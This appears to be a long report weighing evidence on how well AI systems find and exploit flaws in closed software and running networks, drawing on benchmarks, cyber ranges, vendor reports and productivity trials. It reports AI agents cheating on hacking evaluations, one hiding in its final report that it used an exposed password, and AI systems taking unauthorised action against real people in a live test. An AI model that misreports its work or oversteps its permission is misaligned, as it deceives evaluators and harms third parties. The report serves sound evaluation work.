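Unlike Anthropic's examples of Mythos Preview breaking closed software, this study reports how many targets the models searched, including those where they found nothing, so it is much better evidence of how often AI systems succeed. However, a crash is not a working attack, and the researchers classified only about a quarter of the findings across the seven models as flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. The rest could leak information or only crash the machine.

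The results also depended heavily on which parts of Windows the models searched. Three targets that read the contents of disks accounted for 75% of the findings. Sol found 99 of its 116 flaws in those targets and only seven in the three networking targets, which are more similar to a firewall. Testing Sol on the disk software alone would have given a very different impression from testing it on the networking software alone, although all six targets are closed.

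In most runs the models had the function names that Microsoft publishes. When Kim and colleagues removed them, Sol found 37% fewer flaws, though the 95% interval runs from 4% to 54%. The drop occurred only in the software that handles files and disks. Astra's ability to work without names in SRE-Bench may therefore not extend to other models or to searching for flaws. Removing the main tool for reading the binary had a larger effect, reducing the number of flaws found by 67%.

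An earlier study, *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026), looked at other Windows components. Ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex missed up to 15 of 64 vulnerable functions, so even the worst result was 49 found (77%). A system that the researchers built for the purpose found all 64.

Neither study included runs with source code, so they can't show how much the lack of it matters, but they do show that AI systems can find many flaws in commercial software without source code. Windows is probably an easier case than a little-known firewall in one respect, because security researchers have published a lot about how it works.

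### How much AI helps people understand binaries

In the tests described so far, the AI systems worked alone. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement in people's performance when they have an AI system. The main study of uplift in reverse engineering is *Decompiling the Synergy*, from the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. In 2024 and 2025, Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years' experience, and 24 self-described novices, with an average of two.

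Each person analysed two small programs, a server and an encrypted file manager. The researchers chose at random which one the person would analyse with AI help. The help came from models such as GPT-4o, which could summarise functions, suggest names, look for flaws and answer questions. Participants then explained in writing how someone could access a protected file, and two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8. The researchers divided each score by the time taken to get an "understanding rate".

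AI help raised the novices' rate from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, or by about 98% using the unrounded rates. Their rate was then not significantly different from the experts', but with only 24 people in each group, this doesn't prove that the two were equal. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would make the improvement much smaller. Novices using AI varied a lot, making up five of the ten fastest AI users by this measure and nine of the ten slowest.

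The experts' overall rate did not change significantly with AI. They got through four functions that used well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. This fits the wider pattern that AI systems do best on code resembling something public.

The AI also produced many names, comments and other labels that didn't obviously help. With AI, the average number of labels rose from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. People who added more labels themselves tended to understand the program better, but the number of labels the AI added had no such link to understanding. The researchers suggest that choosing a name is part of how people work out what code does, so people who let the AI do it may skip a useful step.

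Asking the AI to look for flaws was the riskiest use. People who used that feature more tended to have lower understanding scores, although they may have used it more because they were already struggling. In three cases the AI reported a flaw that didn't exist, and the participants repeated the claim in their explanations. They also spent far longer than average on the functions involved. According to the researchers' slides, all three submitted a wrong solution early.

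Three false reports in 1,517 AI responses is a rate of 0.2%. EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the study, gives a much worse impression in its summary, saying that AI suggestions led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. The paper reports misunderstandings of any kind in 20 of the 96 explanations, split evenly between people with and without AI. AI errors set people back when they happened, but the study doesn't show that AI made misunderstandings more common overall.

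The study is a poor guide to how much AI would help with something like the hospital's firewall. Both programs had fewer than 500 lines and no protection, and participants weren't allowed to run them. Basque and colleagues found that the most successful participants relied on AI less for long functions, which suggests that these older models would have helped less with larger software. But the newer GPT-6 Astra can analyse programs almost forty times as long without a person's help, so a novice using it might gain far more than 98%.

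## Running systems: tests from outside, real configurations and active defenders

A firewall's binary on a researcher's computer is easier to study than the same firewall running in a hospital. The hospital's staff have chosen the firewall's settings, created accounts on it and connected it to other machines, and someone may be watching its logs. Some of these conditions make an attack easier and others make it harder.

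| Part of a running system | How it can help an attacker | How it can hinder an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A wrong setting can open a way in even if the code has no flaw | A flaw does no harm if the owner has switched off the feature that contains it |
| Accounts | A stolen password, or an account with too many rights, can take the place of a software flaw | Login pages keep outsiders away from most of the program |
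| Neighbouring services | Every connected machine is another possible way in | A second layer of protection may stop an attack that the program would let through |
| Monitoring | Does not help | Alerts can reveal the attack |
| People who respond | May make mistakes under pressure | Can lock accounts and disconnect machines |

Testing AI systems on a copy of the code leaves out misconfigurations they could exploit, so they look weaker than they would be in practice. It also leaves out the chance of being detected, which makes them look stronger. Which omission matters more depends on the organisation. A small clinic where nobody reads the logs is probably easier to attack than a code-only test suggests, while a bank with a good security team could be much harder.

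### Flaws in code and flaws in running systems

A flaw in source code doesn't always give an attacker a way into the system that runs it. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month using AI models to search public government code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model costs. Some were critical, but other protections already covered some of the 407, and the centre doesn't say how many. The teams used public code partly because it had already passed a review, so they could send it to AI companies with little extra checking. Closed systems were left for a second phase.

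The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went further and attacked a copy of its own closed research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which took place in July 2026 or shortly before. The copy held no real data but had the same detection systems as the original. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

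Reading the source code produced the most "high" and "critical" reports. But an engineer who knew the code found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and sorting through them made this method take more human time than any other. Letting an AI system probe the running platform, either alone or directed by a security researcher, worked better. Both approaches uncovered a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' data in five steps. One model found this attack for under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

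A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous AI system's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of the aggressive behaviour as unusual. AISI doesn't report whether its staff could have stopped the attack in time.

This test covered a single system, and the attacker was already inside. But it combined a closed target, a real configuration and real detection software, which few published tests do. For the hospital's risk manager, it suggests that AI systems can exploit mistakes in how a network is set up, and that buying a monitoring product doesn't guarantee anyone will notice.

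### The same targets with and without source code

The most direct comparisons of tests with source code (white-box) and without it (black-box) come from XBOW, a company that sells automated attacks on its customers' running websites. For its internal benchmark, XBOW runs versions of open-source web applications that have known flaws. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reports that GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the source code, GPT-5.5 found so many flaws that the benchmark was no longer useful.

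Less than three weeks later, Ziegler (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 in *Mythos for Offensive Security*. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws when neither model had the source code, and 55% fewer when both had it. If the 18% miss rate for Opus 4.6 also applies to the test without source code, Mythos Preview missed about 10% of flaws there, much like GPT-5.5.

XBOW also took away the running website and left the models with only the code. This hurt their performance more than taking away the code did, although every flaw in the set can be found by reading the code. The scoring rule probably explains part of this, because a model succeeds only if it proves it can exploit the flaw, which is hard without a running website. If a correct description of the flaw had been enough, the source code might have mattered more.

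XBOW's business depends on the value of testing live sites. Ziegler doesn't give the number of targets in either article, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The targets are also open-source projects, whose code a model may remember even in a black-box test, so the black-box results may overstate how well the model would do on closed applications.

Other companies report a large benefit from source code, but their comparisons are less direct. Aikido's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI pentesting* covers more than 1,000 tests and reports seven times as many serious flaws in tests with source code as in "grey-box" tests, where the tester has some inside information but no code. Each finding also took about half as many AI runs. But Aikido sells these tests and doesn't show that the two groups had similar targets. Customers who share their code may have larger applications or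 pay for more thorough tests.

Shannon's *Benchmark results* describes a hacking tool that solved 100 of XBOW's 104 public practice challenges (96%) with access to the source code, about 12 more than the roughly 85% solved in earlier black-box tests. However, the earlier results came from other AI systems and from human testers, and Shannon used an edited version of the challenges without hints. The underlying model could also explain the difference. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, 2026) found that newer models substantially improve the results of the same hacking software, and recommends testing a plain agent with the same model before crediting the software for the results.

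XBOW (2025) also compared its benchmark with live systems after switching its software to GPT-5 in August 2025. The success rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The company then repeated an earlier run on live websites whose owners offer rewards for flaws, and the software broke into nearly twice as many websites in the same time. The benchmark gain therefore carried over to running systems, and may have understated the improvement. But a count of break-ins in a fixed time partly measures speed, and a success rate can't be calculated without the number of websites attempted.

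### What a black-box success rate can hide

In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, read the records of black-box tests instead of relying on the scores. Koyalwar started with 60 deliberately vulnerable web targets and discarded six that were broken. The AI systems received no source code or hints. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 45 of the remaining 54 targets, or 83%.

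Half of the successes did not follow the path the challenge's designers intended, and Koyalwar classifies 27% as genuinely different exploits. Those should count, since a real attacker can use any flaw that works. But some runs took the secret string from the test equipment instead of the target, and six challenges revealed it without any exploitation, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase. Koyalwar doesn't make clear whether these six are the ones already discarded. If they are among the 54, they could raise a model's score by up to 11 percentage points.

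In one run, the AI system had made progress on the intended flaw, then found an exposed password and used it to get the string. Its final report described a normal solution and left out the password. A person reading only the report and the score would have had no reason to doubt the result. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Koyalwar read 54 of the failed attempts and found that in 46 the AI system had attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. Only one was a clear failure to find the flaw. Some of the others resulted from small mistakes, such as sending requests to the wrong address 24 times in a row. Another attempt or a larger budget might have fixed some of these, so the scores are probably too low as a measure of ability. But two methods of estimating how many failures were due to a real lack of ability differed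 by a factor of about five.

These results suggest that the same model's black-box scores can be too high because of shortcuts through the test equipment and too low because of avoidable mistakes. Only the records of each run show how much of either occurred.

### "The Last Ones"

A web application is only one part of an organisation's network. To test attacks on whole networks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

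The results in the table come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), which they updated in August.

| Model | Published | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed |
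|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | Not stated |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 |
| The strongest US models | July–August | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

With only ten attempts per model, small differences mean little. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The overall trend is much clearer. By April only Mythos Preview had completed the attack, and by August four closed-weight models and Kimi K3 had done so.

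Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such an attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.6. A higher token limit would probably raise the scores. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose with the amount of computing used and showed no sign of levelling off.

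The simulated attacker starts inside the network, so the range gives the hospital's risk manager evidence about what could happen after an AI system gets past the firewall, but not about whether one could get past it.

AISI warns that the range is easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the AI system is not penalized for setting off alerts. The designers also made sure that there is a route to the end, which may not be true of a real network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the test can't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

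Tests without defenders could overstate a model's success rate, because even a small chance of detection at each step can stop most long attacks. Suppose that a model completes the attack in 70% of attempts without defenders, and that each of the 32 steps has the same independent chance of alerting a defender who then ends the attack. With a 1% chance per step, the attack goes unnoticed 0.99³² ≈ 73% of the time, and the success rate falls to about 51%. With a 5% chance, it falls to about 14%. These figures only illustrate the possible range, since some steps are more likely to raise alerts than others, and a model that had to avoid alerts might work more quietly.

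### Ranges with defenders

In April 2026, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but in July its ranges still had neither. As of late November, no post title on AISI's blog announced results from a defended range, although results could have appeared elsewhere, such as in a company's report on a new model.

Other researchers have added defenders, most of them AI systems. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders strengthen the network's settings, look for intruders and respond to them during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario, and in several set-ups the defenders stopped every attack. A small specialised model, alias2-mini, defended some of the networks as well as a leading model did. These results are good evidence that an active defence can greatly change the result of a range test.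 They don't show how a hospital's security staff would do, since they may be slower than an AI defender but know their own network better.

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, put Microsoft Defender XDR into a practice network and attacked it with an automated tool called NodeZero. Defender XDR is a commercial endpoint detection and response product, which watches an organisation's computers for signs of an attack. They were studying how well AI systems can adjust such a product, so the results are about defence, but the set-up also shows a problem for tests of attackers. Defender XDR contains AI components that make their own decisions in ways outsiders can't see. Evaluators therefore can't assume that two attempts faced the same defence, which makes realistic results harder to repeat.

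*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) found that AI systems had success rates of about 70% on questions about security knowledge, but 20% to 40% in contests where they attacked each other's services while protecting their own. The rate on robots was 22%. The models are now old, and answering questions is so different from competing that the drop in the contests can't be attributed to the opponents alone. The rates also depended on the software around the model, and a good match between the two improved contest results by a factor of up to 2.6.

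### FrontierCyber

Ranges and practice websites contain flaws that someone planted or already knows about. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, presents a benchmark built mainly from real systems with no planted flaws, including phones, routers, databases and online services. Irregular says in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic use its tests.

Each challenge specifies the target system, the model's starting position and the goal, such as reading a phone's messages. The model can take any route, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden string. The target systems keep their usual protections, and the evaluators reset each system before every run. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, but Irregular labels these separately because they test a different skill.

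Because nobody knows the solution to a challenge in advance, Irregular has to estimate its difficulty before the test. It uses features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the software, how often people have found flaws in it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. For a phone, Irregular starts with an estimate for the most similar software, such as a browser, and multiplies it by factors for the route in, the goal and the device. The result places each challenge in one of four groups, from "Easy" to "Elite". After the test, Irregular compares the estimates with what the models achieved.

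Like the human difficulty labels that NIST examined, the estimates could easily be wrong for individual challenges, so Irregular judges a model by its results across many. But errors that affect a whole type of system would remain. If phones are easier for AI systems than experts expect, adding more phones won't show whether the models are unusually strong or the estimates are too high, unless the later comparison corrects the estimates.

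A failure is also harder to interpret than on "The Last Ones", where a route is known to exist. If a model fails to break into a router, the router may have no flaw that anyone could exploit from that starting position. Irregular reduces this problem by recording partial progress. On one phone, for instance, the evaluators installed an app whose unique name the browser had no permission to see. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a protection, even if it never reaches the goal.

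The benchmark also changes over time, because companies update their products and researchers publish flaws. Irregular records each version as a snapshot, which includes the exact software, settings, goals and scoring rules. Comparisons are valid only between models tested on the same snapshot at about the same time. If one model is tested in June and another in September, someone might publish a useful flaw in between, which would make the second model's test easier. To measure progress over a year, evaluators would have to rerun the old models alongside the new ones.

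So far, Irregular has published examples but no success rates, number of challenges or model names. Models solved some challenges and made partial progress on others, and newer generations did better. In one case, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information on a phone. Irregular is reporting the new flaws to the companies responsible and plans to publish a fuller report.

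The routers are the most relevant part for the hospital because they are closed devices that do similar work to a firewall. But many of the software challenges use open-source programs, such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. An overall score could therefore hide poor or excellent results on network devices unless Irregular reports them separately. Challenges that require the AI system to avoid triggering alerts are so far only a possible extension.

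### Live networks and industrial systems

Testing on an organisation's live network would include all five parts of a running system, but mistakes there can harm people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in July in which AI systems with internet access took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's exercise on a copy of its own platform is a reasonable compromise because it kept the real configuration and detection software without putting users' data at risk. An organisation could also test its response by having its security staff defend such a copy.

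Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and turbines, are even harder to test safely. AISI uses a simulated one called "Cooling Tower", in which a model must complete a seven-step attack. Mythos Preview failed in April 2026, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the failure provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which shows that an AI system can attack a simulated industrial network that has no defenders. A real plant may have older equipment, independent safety systems and operators who notice when a pump behaves strangely.

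Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that Mythos is probably weakest on industrial control systems, medical device firmware and custom-built banking software, because language models do best on material that resembles their training data. The article adds that an attacker with expertise in one of these fields could make up for some of the weakness. The results on SWE-bench and on unfamiliar binaries in mid-2026 support the general argument. However, Mythos Preview's handling of unusual firmware and embedded systems impressed XBOW's testers, though they published no success rate. GPT-6 Astra has since done well on large private binaries.

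None of these tests measures how often an AI system can get through a commercial firewall and into a hospital's network, a working power station or a bank's payment system while security staff are on duty. The evidence covers only parts of the problem, such as analysing closed software or moving through an undefended network. Multiplying the success rates for those parts wouldn't give a reliable answer, because a network that is poorly protected in one way is often poorly protected in others.

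## How open projects differ from private ones in quality and scrutiny

How easily an AI system finds flaws in a program depends partly on how thoroughly others have already searched the code. Security researchers, companies and automated tools have spent years searching OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. The code in a hospital's firewall may have been read by only a few dozen people, all employees of its maker. If earlier searches removed the easy flaws from famous open projects, tests on those projects make AI systems look weaker than they would be on private code. Contamination, where a system has seen the test material in training, makes it look stronger than it would be on private code.

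### What earlier searches leave behind

Suppose an open program and a private one each start with 80 easy flaws and 20 hard ones (the numbers here are invented). Years of public testing remove 90% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones from the open program, leaving 8 easy and 15 hard. Nobody has tested the private program. An AI system that finds 90% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones will find about 10 of the 23 flaws in the open program (44%), but 76 of the 100 in the private one. Testing only the open program would understate the system's success rate on the private one by 32 percentage points.

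Some flaws in famous projects have been hard to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the programme through which Microsoft and others got Mythos Preview, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. A program that few people had examined would probably still contain flaws that are easier to find.

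But this argument applies to searches for new flaws, which most benchmarks don't require. In CyberGym, AI systems have to reproduce flaws that OSS-Fuzz has already found, so the test still includes easy ones. Earlier scrutiny is a better explanation for a model finding little in the current Linux kernel than for a low score on CyberGym.

Many open projects get little scrutiny. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that the security company ControlPlane found many leaked credentials and other weaknesses in the British government's public code. Large vendors, by contrast, pay specialists to search their private code for flaws, and Microsoft has at least two teams doing this for Windows.

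Older research gives little reason to expect a general difference in quality. *A Tale of Four Kernels* (Spinellis, 2008) compared the core code of Windows, Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSolaris on many measures and found that they scored about equally well overall. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) studied published flaws and patches for 17 open and closed products and found that patching depended more on each developer's policy than on whether the code was open. Both studies covered well-known software, so they are weak evidence about a small manufacturer's firmware. For the hospital, how much the maker has tested the firewall probably matters more than the code being closed.

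### Microsoft's tests on its own code

In May 2026 Microsoft announced MDASH, which uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to search source code for flaws, including Microsoft's own closed code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes how it works. Some agents look for possible flaws, others argue for and against each one, and a final group tries to trigger the flaw to prove that it exists. Microsoft reported these results:

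| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| A private driver with 21 planted flaws | 21 found, no false alarms |
| 28 past cases in CLFS, the part of Windows that manages log files | 96% found |
| 7 past cases in the main Windows networking component | 100% found |
| CyberGym's 1,507 flaws in open-source projects | 88.45% reproduced |
| Current Windows networking and login code | 16 new flaws, four of them critical |

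The driver is the best test of unfamiliar code. Microsoft uses it in job interviews for security researchers and has never published it, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen it in training. MDASH still found every flaw, which is good evidence that unfamiliarity is not a major barrier when an AI system has the source code. However, Microsoft planted these flaws, and flaws that programmers make by accident may be harder to spot. With only 21 flaws, a perfect score is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 84%.

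The past cases are real flaws, but MDASH may have had an advantage with them. Microsoft designed its agents after studying past flaws and their patches, and doesn't say whether these 35 were among them. It also wrote a tool specifically for proving flaws in CLFS, and partly credits that tool for the 96%. Microsoft warns that the result doesn't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

The 16 new flaws avoid both problems, since nobody had planted them and no patches existed. An attacker could exploit most of them over a network without a password. But Microsoft doesn't say how much code MDASH searched or how many of its reports engineers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate its success rate or false-alarm rate. The results also come from one vendor, which sells security products and was inviting customers to try MDASH.

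MDASH did better on the private driver than on CyberGym, but the tasks differed, so this doesn't show that private code is easier. MDASH had to identify the flaws in the driver, whereas on CyberGym it had to produce an input that triggered each flaw. Some CyberGym attempts failed only because the input was in the wrong format.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that a later version reached 96.5% and lists ten more Windows flaws. The 96.5% counts any crash, even one caused by a different flaw, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Of the 52 remaining failures, 34 occurred when the system tried to prove a flaw and only eight when it was looking for one. The system's success rate on private code could be at most 3.5 percentage points higher than its CyberGym score, but that score could still be a poor guide to how many new flaws the system would find there.

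These tests show what the maker of the hospital's firewall could do with its own source code. An outside attacker would have to start from the binary, which is much harder for weaker models to analyse.

### Project Glasswing's counts

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives counts for far more software. Anthropic writes there that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software within a month.

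Anthropic's figures come to about 200 flaws per partner, compared with about six per open project among the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as equally severe. This doesn't show that private code is worse, because a partner like Microsoft or Cisco has a huge number of programs, while an open project may be a single small library. The open-project count is also the model's own estimate, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the partners checked their flaws. A fair comparison would need confirmed flaws per thousand lines of code, but Anthropic doesn't say how much code anyone searched.

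Anthropic (2026) also keeps a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it listed:

- 37,966 possible flaws
- 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, of which they judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real
- 5,087 that developers of 680 projects had received reports about, 3,225 of them without the outside review
- 629 that developers had patched

The 94.2% may not hold for the unreviewed flaws, because Anthropic prioritizes the most severe ones. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the developers don't intend to fix. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had released too few details for others to check its claims.

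Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public records about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's developers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the developers rated only 51.3% that way. More findings were marked "withdrawn" (245) than "fixed" (202), which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's figure for real flaws. But fixes take time, and Anthropic may have withdrawn some reports because others had already found the flaw. The severity evidence is stronger because it compares ratings of the same flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

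One of Garrity's examples fits the idea that well-tested projects have few flaws left. Mythos reported five flaws in the download tool curl. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability.

Firefox is a counterexample, because years of expert testing had left many flaws for AI systems to find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Mozilla then fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found while testing Mythos Preview on a later version of Firefox.

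Open and private projects also seem to differ in how quickly they fix flaws. By late May, open-source developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Companies using Anthropic's commercial security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, some of whom had asked for fewer reports. The flaws in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty and severity. If Anthropic's explanation is right, neglected open projects could keep known flaws longer than companies with paid staff, even when both receive equally good reports.

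### AI and fuzzing on Chrome's V8 engine

Past testing makes a project harder for an AI system only if it removed flaws that the system would have found. Most automatic testing of open software uses fuzzing, which tries large numbers of inputs, whereas AI systems can read the code and reason about it. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the two methods on V8, the JavaScript engine that supplies many of ExploitGym's flaws.

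Google runs both a fuzzer called Fuzzilli and an AI system called BigSleep on new V8 code. Fuzzilli usually starts on a change within a few hours, and BigSleep runs once a day. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026 in three ways:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 37 | 45 |

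The lead switches between BigSleep and Fuzzilli twice from row to row. BigSleep's early reports included many configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates. Groß considers the last row the fairest comparison and calls it roughly a tie. That row leaves out cost, which Groß could not compare fairly because Google had not tuned either system to find flaws as cheaply as possible.

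The overlap between the vulnerabilities was 25%. This is probably too low, since a flaw that one tool reports may be fixed before the other can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities from 2023 onwards, Google's researchers estimated an overlap of about 60%. By either estimate, each method finds many flaws that the other misses.

The invented example therefore probably exaggerates the effect of past testing. In it, the same flaws were easy for everyone to find, but years of fuzzing can miss flaws that an AI system finds easily. This may explain why AI systems found so much in Firefox. The effect of past testing could grow, though, because Anthropic and others are now using AI to search the most important open projects. If developers fix what these searches find, new models will be tested on open projects without the flaws that AI finds most easily, while private programs not searched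 this way will still have such flaws.

V8 is only one program, and its developers test it unusually well. The balance between the two methods could be very different for a hospital's record system, where a bug is more likely to show a patient's file to the wrong person than to cause a crash.

### Productivity on open and company code

Trials of how much AI helps programmers are another way to compare open and private projects. In these trials too, results from famous open projects may poorly predict results in other settings.

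METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

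Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI and used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's suggestions were often unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of them.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

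The researchers warn that AI might still help a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code. If so, testing it on mature open projects made it look less useful than it would be elsewhere.

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, whose projects were more varied and sometimes smaller, newer and less mature. Companies have also run trials on their own code. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the largest included 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company.

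| Trial | Projects | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Large, mature open projects | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, original developers | Mainly the same kind | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | More varied open projects | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |
| Three companies | Company code | 26% more tasks completed | Not stated |

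If developers worked the same hours, completing 26% more tasks would mean spending about 21% less time on each. This is close to the 18% reduction for METR's original developers in late 2025, even though those developers worked on open code. But developers can complete more tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so the company figure may overstate the gain. The company trial also used older tools.

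The second METR trial doesn't support the idea that mature projects caused the slowdown. If they had, the new developers should have gained more than the original ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The trial also had a selection problem. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it estimated and calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of that benefit.

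Developers' experience seems to explain more of the difference in gains than whether the code is open. In the company trial, junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code had little or no measurable improvement. This is similar to METR's first result, but on private code. Gains also differed between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a finding that access to GitHub's Copilot assistant increased the number of proposed code changes by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

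The most famous figure, a 55% reduction in time, is a poor guide to either open or private projects. *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces it to an exercise in which 95 developers spent about two hours building a simple web server. Becker and colleagues point out that the training data of AI models probably includes many similar programs.

More recent figures are higher but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the typical respondent thought AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had judged this in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that AI coding tools at least doubled researchers' output, if the quality of the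 code stayed the same. Others at METR disagree, and there is no comparison group to show whether private code contributed to the gain.

### Does closing source code protect against AI?

In 2026 some organisations decided that publishing their code had become too dangerous. The scheduling company Cal.com stopped publishing the code of its main product in April. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, its co-founder compares publishing code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company still publishes a version for hobbyists, but has rewritten the login and data-handling code in the version its customers use.

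NHS England, which runs the health service in England, followed on 29 April, telling its teams to make all code repositories private by 11 May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reports that NHS England would allow public access only in exceptional cases. According to the trade journal HSJ, researchers with access to Mythos had warned NHS England that the model could find severe flaws in open-source software used across the service. One of them, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said restricting access "will not improve security". If the flaws were in software that other organisations publish, making the NHS's own code private would not hide them.

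Critics of closing code made three main arguments. The campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe, in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), pointed out that copies of the code already exist and that attackers can still study the running systems. The news site It's FOSS, responding to Cal.com, argued that fewer people look for flaws in closed code. The British government's digital service said in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* that closing code can hide poor maintenance and reduce the pressure to fix it. Its guidance, published two weeks after the NHS decision, tells public bodies to keep code open by default and close it only where they can describe a specific way that openness could cause harm.

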